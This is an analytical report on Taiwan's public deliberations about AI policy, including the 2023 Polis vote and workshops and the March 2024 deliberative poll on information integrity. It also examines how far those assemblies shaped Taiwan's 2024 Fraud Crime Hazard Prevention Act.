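# Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies and Their Influence on AI Policy

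## The partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project and the 2023 workshops

An alignment assembly is a public deliberation meant to bring ordinary people's views into decisions about how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held its first in 2023, combining an online vote with two workshops on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. In March 2024 it held another assembly online, on AI and the reliability of information. Taiwan has since passed laws on fraudulent advertising and on AI, but it is not clear how much the assemblies influenced either law.

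The name "Alignment Assemblies" comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit launched in August 2022 by Divya Siddarth, a former social scientist at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind. Researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, and CIP was concerned with which people that should include. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* argues that societies normally leave building technology to technologists, choosing what to build to investors, and handling the harms to regulators, who take decades. It argues that AI spreads too fast and has too many uses for this approach. CIP therefore proposed to assemble members of the public and take their views directly to the few bodies with power over AI, starting with the laboratories and policymakers. In *Shaping artificial intelligence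 through collective intelligence*, Andresen (2023) reported the founders' view that people can say what worries them about AI, while experts know which of those worries a test could measure.

CIP listed Audrey Tang, who led the ministry until May 2024, as a member of its alignment assemblies team. Tang had known Polis, the voting tool used in the 2023 round, since a 2015 dispute over how Taiwan should treat Uber.

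On 25 May 2023 the ministry became an official partner of CIP. In its announcement, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023), the ministry committed to a public dialogue in July through the Ideathon, a contest for ideas, and to deliberative workshops in August. It hoped to build agreement in Taiwan about what people need and fear from AI, and to pass the results to policymakers and developers. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, was already drafting a basic law on AI by then, so the assemblies cannot explain why Taiwan set out to write one, though they might have influenced some of its content.

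### Which assemblies Taiwan ran

Tang has sometimes counted more assemblies than the ministry held. In *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, a late 2023 transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that "we have hosted four assemblies" and described one at the Summit for Democracy in March, one with OpenAI in June, the Taiwanese round, and one with Anthropic in October. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists the ministry as partner only for the Taiwanese round.

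Tang's "we" is fair enough for the summit exercise, since Tang led a session there and the ministry dates its work with CIP from that event. The other two exercises were American. In June, CIP asked 1,000 people, chosen to match the US population, to rank possible endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public and to add their own. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI had agreed beforehand to attend a roundtable and respond to the findings. Participants wanted regulation, and their top-ranked statement was a warning against relying too heavily on systems that nobody fully understands.

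Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the October exercise, in which about 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the rules that won support across opinion groups, and a matching model on principles its own staff had written. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in one test. Because only the principles differed, Anthropic could attribute the difference to the public's input. The Taiwanese workshops included no such comparison, so their effects are much harder to trace.

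### How Polis works

Polis starts with a question and a few statements from the organiser. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to it, but they can write their own statements for others to vote on. The list soon grows too long for anyone to finish. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) explains that the software therefore has to choose which statements each person sees next.

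Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who built the tool, describe its mathematics in *Polis*. The software keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where somebody has not voted, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It then finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most and plots everyone on a flat map, so that people who vote alike are close together. Finally, it tries dividing the map into two to five clusters and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. It normally leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

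A much smaller invented case shows the idea. Eight people vote on three statements:

| Person | Schools should ban chatbots | AI will improve most jobs | AI-made pictures need a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | disagree | agree |
| 2 | agree | disagree | agree |
| 3 | agree | disagree | agree |
| 4 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 5 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 6 | disagree | agree | agree |
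| 7 | disagree | agree | agree |
| 8 | disagree | agree | pass |

Persons 1 to 5 vote alike on chatbots and jobs, and persons 6 to 8 vote the opposite way on both. Dividing the map in two separates these groups. The chatbot ban and the picture label each have five supporters out of eight, so a simple count would rank them equally. Polis also scores statements by their support across groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula, which estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies the estimates together. Each estimate is the group's agree votes on the statement plus one, divided by all its votes on the statement plus two. The additions keep a few early votes from having too much influence.

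The estimates for the chatbot ban are 6/7 among persons 1 to 5 and 1/5 among persons 6 to 8, which multiply to about 0.17. The estimates for the label are 4/7 and 3/5, which multiply to about 0.34. The label scores twice as high on the same number of votes because a statement gets a low score if even one group strongly opposes it.

The score depends on how participants are grouped, and the grouping is less reliable than it looks on the maps. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and noted that the software always looks for at least two groups, whether or not opinion is divided. Each update to the grouping also builds on the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

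High agreement is also common on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, about 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. This may be partly because Polis favors popular statements when it selects what to show participants. Other things being equal, a statement that all ten of its voters agreed with was 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that all ten disagreed with. Taiwan's site, polis.tw, runs an adapted copy of the software and may differ in detail, but 90 percent agreement on Polis still means less than 90 percent agreement in an opinion poll.

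### The online vote of July 2023

The ministry called its 2023 round "Democratizing AI Futures" and hired a team from National Chengchi University to run the workshops. The Polis vote came before the workshops. Huang (2023) described it in *Democratizing AI* as a way to gather the views of Ideathon attendees, so it did not start from a cross-section of the public. Participants could sign in through outside identity systems. Tang explained in *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI* that the maintainers of polis.tw had added this feature to confirm that voters were real.

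By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements. This was a typical size, as the median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 332 participants and 128 statements. But the average participant here voted on only about 21 statements, a sixth of the total, and Polis placed just 260 of the 403 in groups, presumably because the rest had voted too little. The main source for the results is *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Its English text contains a few errors, which the table below corrects from the Chinese version, *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*. For the most popular statements, the ministry published only the share who agreed.

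| Statement, in brief | Agree | Disagree | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should name the sources it draws on | 95% | not given | 145 |
| Intellectual property and legal liability need close study as human and machine work blur | 94% | not given | 155 |
| Civil servants need training before they use AI at work | 92% | not given | 166 |
| Final judgment on AI matters belongs to humans | 92% | not given | 152 |
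| Rules for AI should reflect many cultures, not one country's views | 88% | not given | 171 |
| Things people make mean more than things AI makes | 60% | 20% | 163 |
| Fear of new technology is exaggerated, and people can use it without understanding it | 55% | 34% | 185 |
| Widespread AI will bring a "no-truth era" | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| Government can be trusted to use AI in its work | 36% | 35% | 48 |

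Most of the popular statements would be hard to vote against and commit nobody to much. The exception is the demand that AI output cite its sources, which a regulator could turn into a rule, although the statement does not specify who should enforce it. Voters were not asking for a label saying that a machine made the output.

Most statements that the organisers classed as divisive still drew more support than opposition. The main split was over whether to trust the government to use AI, and only 48 people voted on that. Together with the 92 percent support for training civil servants, this split suggests that participants expected officials to use AI but were not yet sure they would use it well.

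Polis sorted the voters into three groups. The university team described Group A as valuing human contact and expecting AI to change some things, Group B as fairly neutral, and Group C as optimistic about AI as a tool. The team saw no serious conflict between the groups, and described the majority as positive about generative AI but in favour of controls in some areas. Given how Polis forms groups, these three are best read as a rough sketch of this conversation. The organisers used the disagreements, along with foreign trends and debate in Taiwan, to choose six topics for the workshops: government use of AI, supervision and new law, telling true information from false, open data, intellectual property, and the effects of AI on education and human thinking.

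### The workshops in Taipei and Tainan

The workshops, held in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September, had 95 participants in total. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* reports that Tsung-Tsong Wu attended in Tainan. Wu was the minister in charge of the National Science and Technology Council, which later drafted the original AI Basic Act bill.

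Each day opened with a short play. In one scene, an employee with only hours to spare uses AI to make an entry for a picture competition, and a reviewer objects that parts of it come from other people's work. In another, a schoolboy shares a program for altering photographs, and a classmate uses it to make a picture of him crying. Participants then sat at six tables, one per topic, each planned for six community members, two experts and two facilitators. They spent one session on the benefits and dangers of AI and the next on what to do about them, sorting their proposals into laws, government programmes and competitions.

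Most tables at the Taipei workshop thought AI users should have to state clearly where material came from, though a few thought this unnecessary. Some wanted ways to remove personal data or let people withdraw their own. The Taipei participants also asked the government to issue guidance showing companies and users how tracing sources could work and what harm it might do. Participants in Tainan went further and called for compulsory identification codes on finished works and labels on those made by AI. Either the government or a network of volunteers could do the checking. One Tainan conclusion was that categories for AI work are pointless if nobody can detect the AI.

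Participants largely agreed on the need for courses in using AI and in judging whether information is reliable, which groups in Tainan named as a key skill for the next generation. Participants in Taipei were more concerned about whether workers or their employers would benefit if AI saves labour. They also suggested regular public hearings and urged companies to set up internal AI review committees or teams like those that fact-check news.

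Most participants wanted clear national rules so that businesses and researchers would know the limits and could innovate without fear of breaking the law. They also wanted the people affected to have a say in setting those limits. A government could meet that request with either strict or permissive rules, as long as it wrote them plainly.

One purpose of the workshops was to help revise the Ideathon's entry rules, so participants discussed how competitions should treat work made with AI. Most Taipei tables saw no need for a separate AI category if entrants recorded how much AI they had used, while Tainan favoured separate classes based on the share of AI in the work.

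### Who took part, and what the organisers could promise

Most of the participants were Ideathon contestants who volunteered, and the organisers invited experts to join them. More than 60 percent of participants worked in digital technology or design, 61 percent were men, and over 87 percent were under 50. About 17 percent came from government. The organisers acknowledged that the design field was overrepresented and suggested that later events give more thought to who takes part. The ministry recruited participants at random for the March 2024 assembly.

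The organisers assigned the volunteers to topics at random and acknowledged that what people said at the tables ranged from research and practical experience to guesswork. They wrote that few people yet understood the practical limits of AI, and that its problems called for people who had worked with it more than for agreement among citizens. This view is in tension with the aim in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies*, which was for everyone to help decide the direction of AI.

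CIP nevertheless expected the results to shape the Ideathon directly and to enter government policy over the following year. Tang said after the workshops that the ministry would use the discussions to adjust a Taiwanese language model, and claimed in 2024 that they had helped produce guiding documents for TAIDE, a publicly funded model. The ministry also planned to work with a think tank under the council on rules and training for officials who use AI. Any such rules would also have drawn on the Executive Yuan's guidelines on generative AI in government, which were issued at about the time of the workshops. The ministry exhibited systems that complied with those guidelines.

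On the results page, the organisers call the discussions a legitimate foundation for national governance, which is a strong claim to base on 95 people drawn largely from a contest's mailing list and the organisers' own invitations. They are more careful further down the page. They wrote that carrying out the recommendations was up to the agencies with the legal power to do so, that participants rarely have the energy to follow a policy for years afterwards, and that a deliberative event could not guarantee any effect on policy.

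## The March 2024 assembly on AI and information integrity

For its next assembly, the ministry recruited beyond the people who already entered its contests by sending text messages to random phone numbers. Several hundred people met online on 23 March 2024. The ministry also narrowed the subject from AI in general to information integrity, which means that people can rely on the accuracy of the information they encounter while seeing a variety of ideas. In *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024), Tang explained that the ministry had used the 2023 round to discover what worried people about AI. By 2024 almost everyone had encountered scams or misleading content online, so the ministry wanted to find out quickly which remedies had support.

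### How a deliberative poll works

The ministry chose a deliberative poll, a method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, introduced in the 1990s. Many people who answer ordinary polls have given the subject little thought, and Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think after hearing the arguments. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced reading material, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants do not have to agree or persuade each other. To find out whether the discussion changed their opinions, researchers usually compare them with a control group, which answers both surveys but does not deliberate.

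Fishkin's team at first brought participants together in person and trained moderators to stay neutral. Since 2018 it has also used an online platform, which *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes. Participants click a button to speak and get 45 seconds before the turn passes to the next person in a visible queue. Anyone who stays silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may mention an argument the group has barely discussed. The group votes on when to move to the next topic. The software transcribes the discussion and alerts human supervisors to possible abuse, but it does not correct false statements or summarise what was said.

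Ministry staff described the automated moderator as an AI robot at the head of each table, though it works more like a timekeeper. It seems to do that job well enough. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings.

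### Who took part

The ministry sent 200,000 messages from 111, a number reserved for government texts. Tang said about 170,000 arrived. They produced 1,760 valid replies, just under 1 percent of the messages sent. A team from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran the event for the ministry, then selected participants to match the population by gender, age and region. It also wanted about half to be people who used a computer or the internet at work, because 53.6 percent of Taiwan's employees did.

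The sample was not entirely random. The organisers planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks and to put them in five groups of their own. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that 447 people attended in 44 groups, 12 of which consisted of digital practitioners. The ministry does not explain the increase from five groups to 12, but the extra practitioners presumably came from the people who answered the text message, 573 of whom also worked in digital jobs. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 participants stayed throughout and completed both surveys.

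### The afternoon's discussion

Seven scholars had advised on a briefing booklet, which introduced generative AI and set out arguments for and against each proposal. Two videos of about four and a half minutes each opened the discussions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the four questions, which in plainer words were:

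1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more strictly, or should the government supervise them more closely?
2. In what ways should platforms apply AI to the analysis of new threats to information integrity?
3. What should platforms do with AI so that their users can keep information reliable?
4. How should platforms raise the standards for information integrity with the help of AI?

The last three questions assume that platforms should use AI for these purposes. Participants could debate the means, but the agenda left little opportunity to argue that platforms should not judge content at all.

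The groups also had little time, with two hours of discussion scheduled across two sessions. On the platform's usual settings, 15 minutes of each session go to writing questions for the experts and about five to instructions. That leaves about 40 minutes per session to discuss two of the four topics, or four minutes of speech for each member of a group of ten. According to the platform's records, people spent an average of about 75 minutes in the discussion rooms. Tang's description in *Conversation with Stanford graduate students* (2024) of participants "talking very deeply for an entire day" therefore overstates how long they talked, even counting the separate session with experts.

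Each group chose two questions for that session. Tang has since said that participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further. The platform requires less agreement than that, since members rank the questions their group has written and those with the best combined rankings go forward.

The ministry sorted the questions into ten concerns, many of them about enforcement. Participants wanted to know how Taiwan could make foreign companies pay fines, and whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. They asked how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech, and whether the government's technology could keep up. They also asked whether citizens should help make policy alongside the experts.

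### What participants supported

The surveys asked people to rate each proposal from 0 to 10. The ministry counted scores of 6 to 10 as support, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as opposition. The table gives the results for all 17 proposals, with the change in percentage points since the first survey. The numbers on the left refer to the four discussion questions.

| Question | Proposal, in brief | Support afterwards | Change |
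|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| 1 | Government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| 1 | Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| 1 | Government should have offending AI systems suspended until reviewed and corrected | 83.5% | −6.9 |
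| 2 | Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| 2 | Platforms should require users to label or watermark AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| 2 | Platforms should automatically detect and label posts containing AI content | 88.4% | −4.4 |
| 2 | Platforms should tell users who have met misinformation and correct it | 82.1% | −6.7 |
| 2 | Platforms should offer training to users who often meet misinformation | 75.0% | not given |
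| 3 | The AI Evaluation Center should test language models for information integrity | 87.9% | not given |
| 3 | Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 90.1% | −2.7 |
| 3 | Platforms' generative AI should rely mainly on internationally accredited information | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| 3 | Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate standards, pending review | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| 4 | Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |
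| 4 | Platforms should teach users to identify sources and AI content | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| 4 | Platforms should make it easy to report content and to appeal | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| 4 | An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |

Support fell for 14 of the 15 proposals with a published change, yet all of them kept a majority and most kept a very large one. Support can fall without opposition rising, since someone who moved from 6 to 5 became neutral. The ministry interprets the change as attitudes becoming cautious rather than extreme, which fits the figures.

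Teaching users and making it easier to report content are mild requests, but they lost more support than heavy fines did. Support for government responsibility hardly changed. This pattern does not really suggest that participants became more lenient towards the platforms because they learned the drawbacks of strict regulation.

Many of the changes are also small. Ignoring the weighting of answers, a fall of 3.2 points among 436 people is a net loss of about 14 supporters. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size if more than about 50 people in total started or stopped supporting the proposal. The ministry tested changes in average scores for statistical significance but did not include the outcomes in its English results.

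Support for disclosing algorithms fell by about 120 people, a drop too large to be due to chance. Participants may have heard that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help deceivers avoid detection, but this is a guess. The ministry offers no explanation, and neither the briefing booklet nor the group transcripts appear to be public.

The survey did not settle the first discussion question, because it asked about platforms and government separately and people could agree that each should bear the primary responsibility. At least 71 percent must have agreed with both. The ministry highlighted the 85 percent who chose platforms and described this as support for stronger self-regulation, although slightly more people assigned the primary responsibility to the government and about as many wanted it to impose heavy fines. The safest reading is that participants wanted someone to act and had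 no strong preference about who.

Participants' views of AI became more mixed. The share who thought it had a positive effect on daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5 percent, while the share who saw a negative effect more than doubled, from 16.1 to 34.9 percent. Their average score on a knowledge quiz also rose by about half a question after the event.

### How far the results can be trusted

Tang told the British visitors that the sampling was at least as rigorous as that of the most rigorous polls. This claim is hard to accept because about 99 in every 100 messages got no valid reply. People who answer a text about AI are probably more interested in AI than people who ignore one, and matching respondents to the population by age, gender and region does not remove that difference.

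About 88 percent of those surveyed had a college or graduate degree, and about 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, far above the organisers' target for the latter group. The organisers weighted the answers by gender, age and region to bring the sample into line with the population, but this could not correct the imbalance in education or type of work. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

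Tang defended holding the assembly only online by saying that its subject concerned people who use the internet, as nearly everyone in Taiwan does. Some older participants were glad to avoid the journey to Taipei or Tainan. That is a fair answer about access, but some people may have stayed away for other reasons. Jungherr (2025) argues that a deliberation loses legitimacy if certain groups opt out because AI makes them uncomfortable. An invitation to discuss AI under an automated moderator could easily put off people whose doubts the ministry needed to hear.

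Even so, the imbalance in education alone could not overturn the largest majorities. If half of all adults had no higher education and only a third of that half wanted heavy fines, while the other half thought like the assembly, about 59 percent of adults would still want them. The same assumptions would turn the majority for disclosing algorithms into a minority, so that result is much weaker evidence of opinion in the country as a whole.

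Recruitment was also clearly better than in 2023. Over 87 percent of the 2023 workshop participants were under 50, whereas 29 percent of those surveyed in 2024 were 60 or older. The share of men fell from 61 to 51 percent. No company or campaign could fill the groups with its own supporters, except among the professionals whom the organisers approached through companies and networks.

Unlike a single poll, the two surveys of the same people also showed that large majorities still supported most of the proposals after an afternoon in which the platform had displayed arguments against them. The ministry reported no control group, so the surveys could not show that the discussion caused the changes.

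This matters because people's answers can change when they retake a survey, even without any discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines two international deliberative polls on the same platform, in which over 7,000 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions. In these control groups, the spread of opinion widened on only 3 of 115 questions, and people with extreme views moderated them almost as much as those who had deliberated. Since people drift towards the average from both sides, this would not by itself lower overall support, so it probably does not explain the 27.5-point fall on algorithms. But it might account for some of the smaller changes in Taiwan.

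The ministry also used the surveys to measure trust in itself, which rose by 9.2 points to 68.2 percent. Some rise was to be expected, because participants had just spent an afternoon at an event the ministry commissioned. By Tang's account, legislators asked whether the public trusted the ministry to hold platforms to account, and Tang cited a figure of more than 85 percent in response. That figure matches the share who thought the government should take primary responsibility, not the share who trusted the ministry.

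Two of the published figures are inconsistent. The ministry counts 233 men and 213 women among its 436 respondents, which makes 446. Its percentages fit 223 men, so 233 is almost certainly a typing error. The discrepancy in the number of groups is harder to explain. The ministry reports 44 groups, but Gelauff and colleagues list 60 rooms over the two sessions, or about 30 at a time. Neither discrepancy affects the main results, but both would be easier to resolve if the full data were public.

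### How the ministry summed up the results

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced three outcomes in its first summary of the assembly, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*. The first was that the public should help make AI policy, including rules on penalties. The second was that large platforms should identify trustworthy information or give people a reliable way to verify it. The third was that these platforms should manage information and keep it secure, so that people can more easily choose platforms they trust. The summary contained no survey figures.

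Four days after the assembly, Tang told the Stanford students that participants favoured more oversight of platforms and the use of digital signatures, which link an online action to a person whose identity an approved authority has confirmed. Tang said this applied especially to paid influence, such as advertising, and later described the whole assembly as a response to scam advertisements. But none of the 17 survey proposals mentions advertising or digital signatures. The closest match is in the ministry's written account of the discussions, where participants leaned towards giving every user a unique anonymous digital ID. Tang said that staff drafting policy afterwards read the discussion records themselves rather than relying on an AI summary. Outsiders do not have those records, so they can check such claims only against the survey.

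On 17 April Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang described a three-part consensus close to the March summary, now with digital signatures as an example of how platforms could verify information. Tang also promised to hold at least two assemblies a year. The ministry used "consensus" to mean views with wide support, since participants in a deliberative poll are not asked to reach a consensus.

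Tang then asked the companies to clearly mark interactions with generative AI and cite its sources, and to suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, pending review. Tang also asked that the makers of AI tools mark the media those tools generate, for example with watermarks or signatures showing where it came from.

In the survey, 86.9 percent supported something very similar to the request to suspend deceivers. The other two requests differ from the survey in important ways. One survey question was whether AI should draw on diverse sources, which an AI system can do without naming any of them. The demand for citations has clearer support in the 2023 Polis vote, where 95 percent agreed that AI content should name the sources it draws on. On watermarks, 89.7 percent wanted platforms to make their users label AI content, while Tang asked the toolmakers to label it themselves. That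 may work better, since deceivers have good reason to leave off labels, but the published survey did not include the idea.

After the meeting, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said in a press release, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, that it would keep urging platforms to identify and analyse information. It described the 450 people invited as "experts, scholars, citizens, communities, and digital professionals", although in March it had called them everyday citizens. The March description left out the digital practitioners, and the later one did not clearly distinguish the people who deliberated from the experts who answered their questions.

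Tang's requests left out several popular proposals. The government would have had to impose heavy fines and suspend offending AI systems itself, so it made sense to leave those proposals out of a meeting about voluntary commitments. But 79 percent of participants wanted an independent civic group to oversee fact-checking, and the ministry could have asked the companies to accept that.

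## The law on fraudulent advertising and the assembly's part in it

The heavy fines that Tang left out of the April meeting required a law, and in July 2024 Taiwan passed one that covers only fraud. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, or Fraud Act, requires large platforms to check who is behind each advertisement and lets scam victims claim their losses from a platform that ignores a warning. The two most important rules were already law for investment advertisements, and before the assembly met, the ministry was already planning to extend them, though Tang has since described the rules as the assembly's work.

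### Earlier laws and plans

Fraud was a political problem in Taiwan well before 2024. The Control Yuan, which investigates the conduct of government bodies, cites official figures that put fraud losses in 2022 at NT$7.33 billion (roughly US$240 million). The cabinet issued a national anti-fraud programme in July 2022. On 16 May 2023 the legislature raised the maximum prison sentence for fraud committed with deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) to seven years (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes*, 2023).

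While that change was aimed at scammers, another in 2023 was aimed at platforms. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice lists the Securities Investment Trust and Consulting Act among five laws that the government amended to fight fraud. A Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, carried in December 2025 by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, reported that the new rules required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Tang explained at the time that a platform that left a scam advertisement up after a warning would owe the victims what they had lost.

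Tang and Meta's staff gave different accounts of how well this worked. Tang said in March 2024 that the government had not needed to fine Facebook, which had "complied magically". According to the documents in Carrier Management, Meta asked for more time, got it, and still failed to satisfy the regulators. The frustrated regulators then demanded that Meta verify all its advertisers. By this account, the Fraud Act's central rule resulted from a failed attempt to enforce a narrower one.

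Tang was already planning the wider rule before the assembly. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, recorded in the days before the event, Tang told visitors from Washington that identity checks would extend that year from political advertisements to all advertisements, using digital signatures. Facebook had accepted the checks on political advertisements in 2019. Tang also wanted to make platforms liable for "each and every harm", as they already were for investment scams. The ministry's briefing to the legislature, *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, has figures up to 4 March and includes signature checks for online investment advertisements. It also promotes a bill to give electronic signatures a firmer legal footing.

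The conversation with the Washington visitors is also good evidence of the assembly's purpose. Tang wanted to learn which measures people of all parties would consider proportionate, and then to tell those responsible for the anti-fraud law, "This is what the people across parties already want, so please pass it". The participants could affect how far the law went, but Tang expected them to support a law the government already had in mind.

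### From the assembly to the Act

Formal drafting seems to have started just after the assembly. Lo Cheng-chung, a law professor writing in the Taipei Times on 15 April, said the cabinet had called several ministries together earlier that month to work on the law. Some decisions about the bill came before then. Four days after the assembly, Tang told the Stanford students that its definition of an advertising platform deliberately excluded Wikipedia and PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board, because neither lets people pay to have a post shown more widely.

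At the meeting with AI companies on 17 April, Tang said the coming law would "incorporate some of these measures", meaning those that participants had supported. This statement is the clearest link in the 2024 record between the assembly and the Act. The ministry had taken charge of regulating large advertising platforms that week.

The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly, and Tang attended the news conference, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The bill already included the main duties. Platforms would have to verify and disclose their advertisers, remove fraudulent advertisements, suspend suspected fraudsters and appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, according to the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024).

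The legislature passed the bill on 12 July, and the Act took effect on 31 July. Most of its 58 articles deal with banks, telephone companies, prison sentences and help for victims, none of which the assembly had discussed. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) presents the Act as one of four anti-fraud laws that the legislature passed within a week. The others gave investigators new powers and tightened the rules on money laundering.

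On 16 September the ministry named Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok as the companies whose platforms the rules would cover. Detailed rules followed on 30 November, according to the ministry's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). The platforms had to verify and disclose advertisers from 1 January 2025.

### What platforms must do

The law, printed in full in the Presidential Office's official gazette, *總統府公報 第 7734號* (2024), requires platforms to verify both the client who places an advertisement and whoever pays for it. They may use a digital signature, a rapid identity check or another similarly secure method. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide from the Taipei law firm Winkler Partners, explains that the method depends on the advertiser's risk and can be as simple as a one-time password or a comparison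 of bank account details. These requirements are looser than Tang intended. Tang had told the Stanford students that all advertisers would have to use digital signatures, because scammers could easily get past checks based on photographs of documents or video of a face.

Each advertisement must be labeled as an advertisement and must identify the client and the payer. If the platform has verified both parties and considers them low-risk, naming one of them is enough. The advertisement must also disclose any deepfake or AI-generated image of a person.

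A platform that knows an advertisement is fraudulent must remove or restrict it, suspend the account behind it and give the advertiser's details to the police. The ministry's rules give it 24 hours to act after a notice from the police or another authority. A platform that fails to do this is jointly liable for victims' losses with the advertiser and whoever paid for the advertisement. For example, someone who loses NT$1 million to a false investment advertisement can claim the whole sum from the platform if it ignored a notice. The victim can claim only from the scammers, who may be impossible to find, if the platform removed the advertisement in time and suspended the account.

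Fines for failing to remove an advertisement or suspend an account run from NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, and up to NT$100 million (about US$3.2 million) in serious cases. Fines for failing to verify or disclose an advertiser run from NT$200,000 to NT$5 million, and up to NT$25 million in serious cases.

If a platform's serious failure to remove advertisements or suspend accounts continues after a fine, the Act also lets the ministry convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to slow traffic to the platform. If that does not work, the ministry can order them to block access. If a foreign company refuses to appoint a representative, its platform can be blocked without being slowed first. But the Act left the cabinet to decide when these powers would start, and in June 2025 Winkler Partners noted that the ministry had still not issued the criteria for a serious violation.

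### Objections to the law

In June 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, AmCham Taiwan, the American chamber of commerce, called for rules on platform liability that would protect freedom of expression in its *2024 digital economy position paper*. It also wanted simpler procedures for official requests to remove content or hand over personal data.

The first concern has some basis in the Act. A platform that leaves a fraudulent advertisement up may have to pay the victims, but Article 38 protects it from claims by users whose advertisements or accounts it restricts under the Act. A cautious company will therefore remove advertisements it is unsure about, including some from honest businesses. The Act requires platforms to be objective and diligent when they suspend accounts, but an advertiser harmed by a mistake can claim little.

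The complaint that laws and authorities overlap is also fair. Both the securities law and the Fraud Act cover investment advertisements, and removal notices can come from the police, the digital ministry or the agency that oversees the relevant business. The simplified disclosure for low-risk advertisers reduces the work somewhat, but platforms still have to answer to just as many authorities.

On free speech, Tang answered that the government was "just targeting advertisers" and leaving general speech alone. The ministry later said in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta* that it had spoken with the platforms several times while drafting the Act and its rules, and that they had been willing to comply.

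Tang's answer fits the verification rule better than the Act as a whole. Under Article 33, platforms must restrict or remove any content, paid or unpaid, once the authorities notify them that it is suspected of involving fraud. Article 42 lets agencies and police order internet providers to block fraudulent websites in an emergency. Neither article requires a court order. Tang has nevertheless said that Taiwan "did not do any content-level censorship" and regulated only who was posting and how they behaved. Deciding that a post is a scam means judging its content, even if most people would accept the removal of scams.

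### Tang's later account

In later talks, Tang has given a simple account of how the law came about. Participants proposed that advertisers sign their advertisements, that platforms be liable for the full loss from a scam, and that the government slow connections to platforms that refused to cooperate. According to Tang, all three ideas survived a final vote, more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the package, the rest could live with it, and so it became law.

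No such vote appears in the published results, and none of the 17 survey proposals covered signed advertisements, compensation for victims or slower connections. Several proposals got about 85 percent support, including heavy fines for the misuse of AI, which is probably where Tang's figure comes from. But the survey had no question on whether people who withheld support could accept a package of measures.

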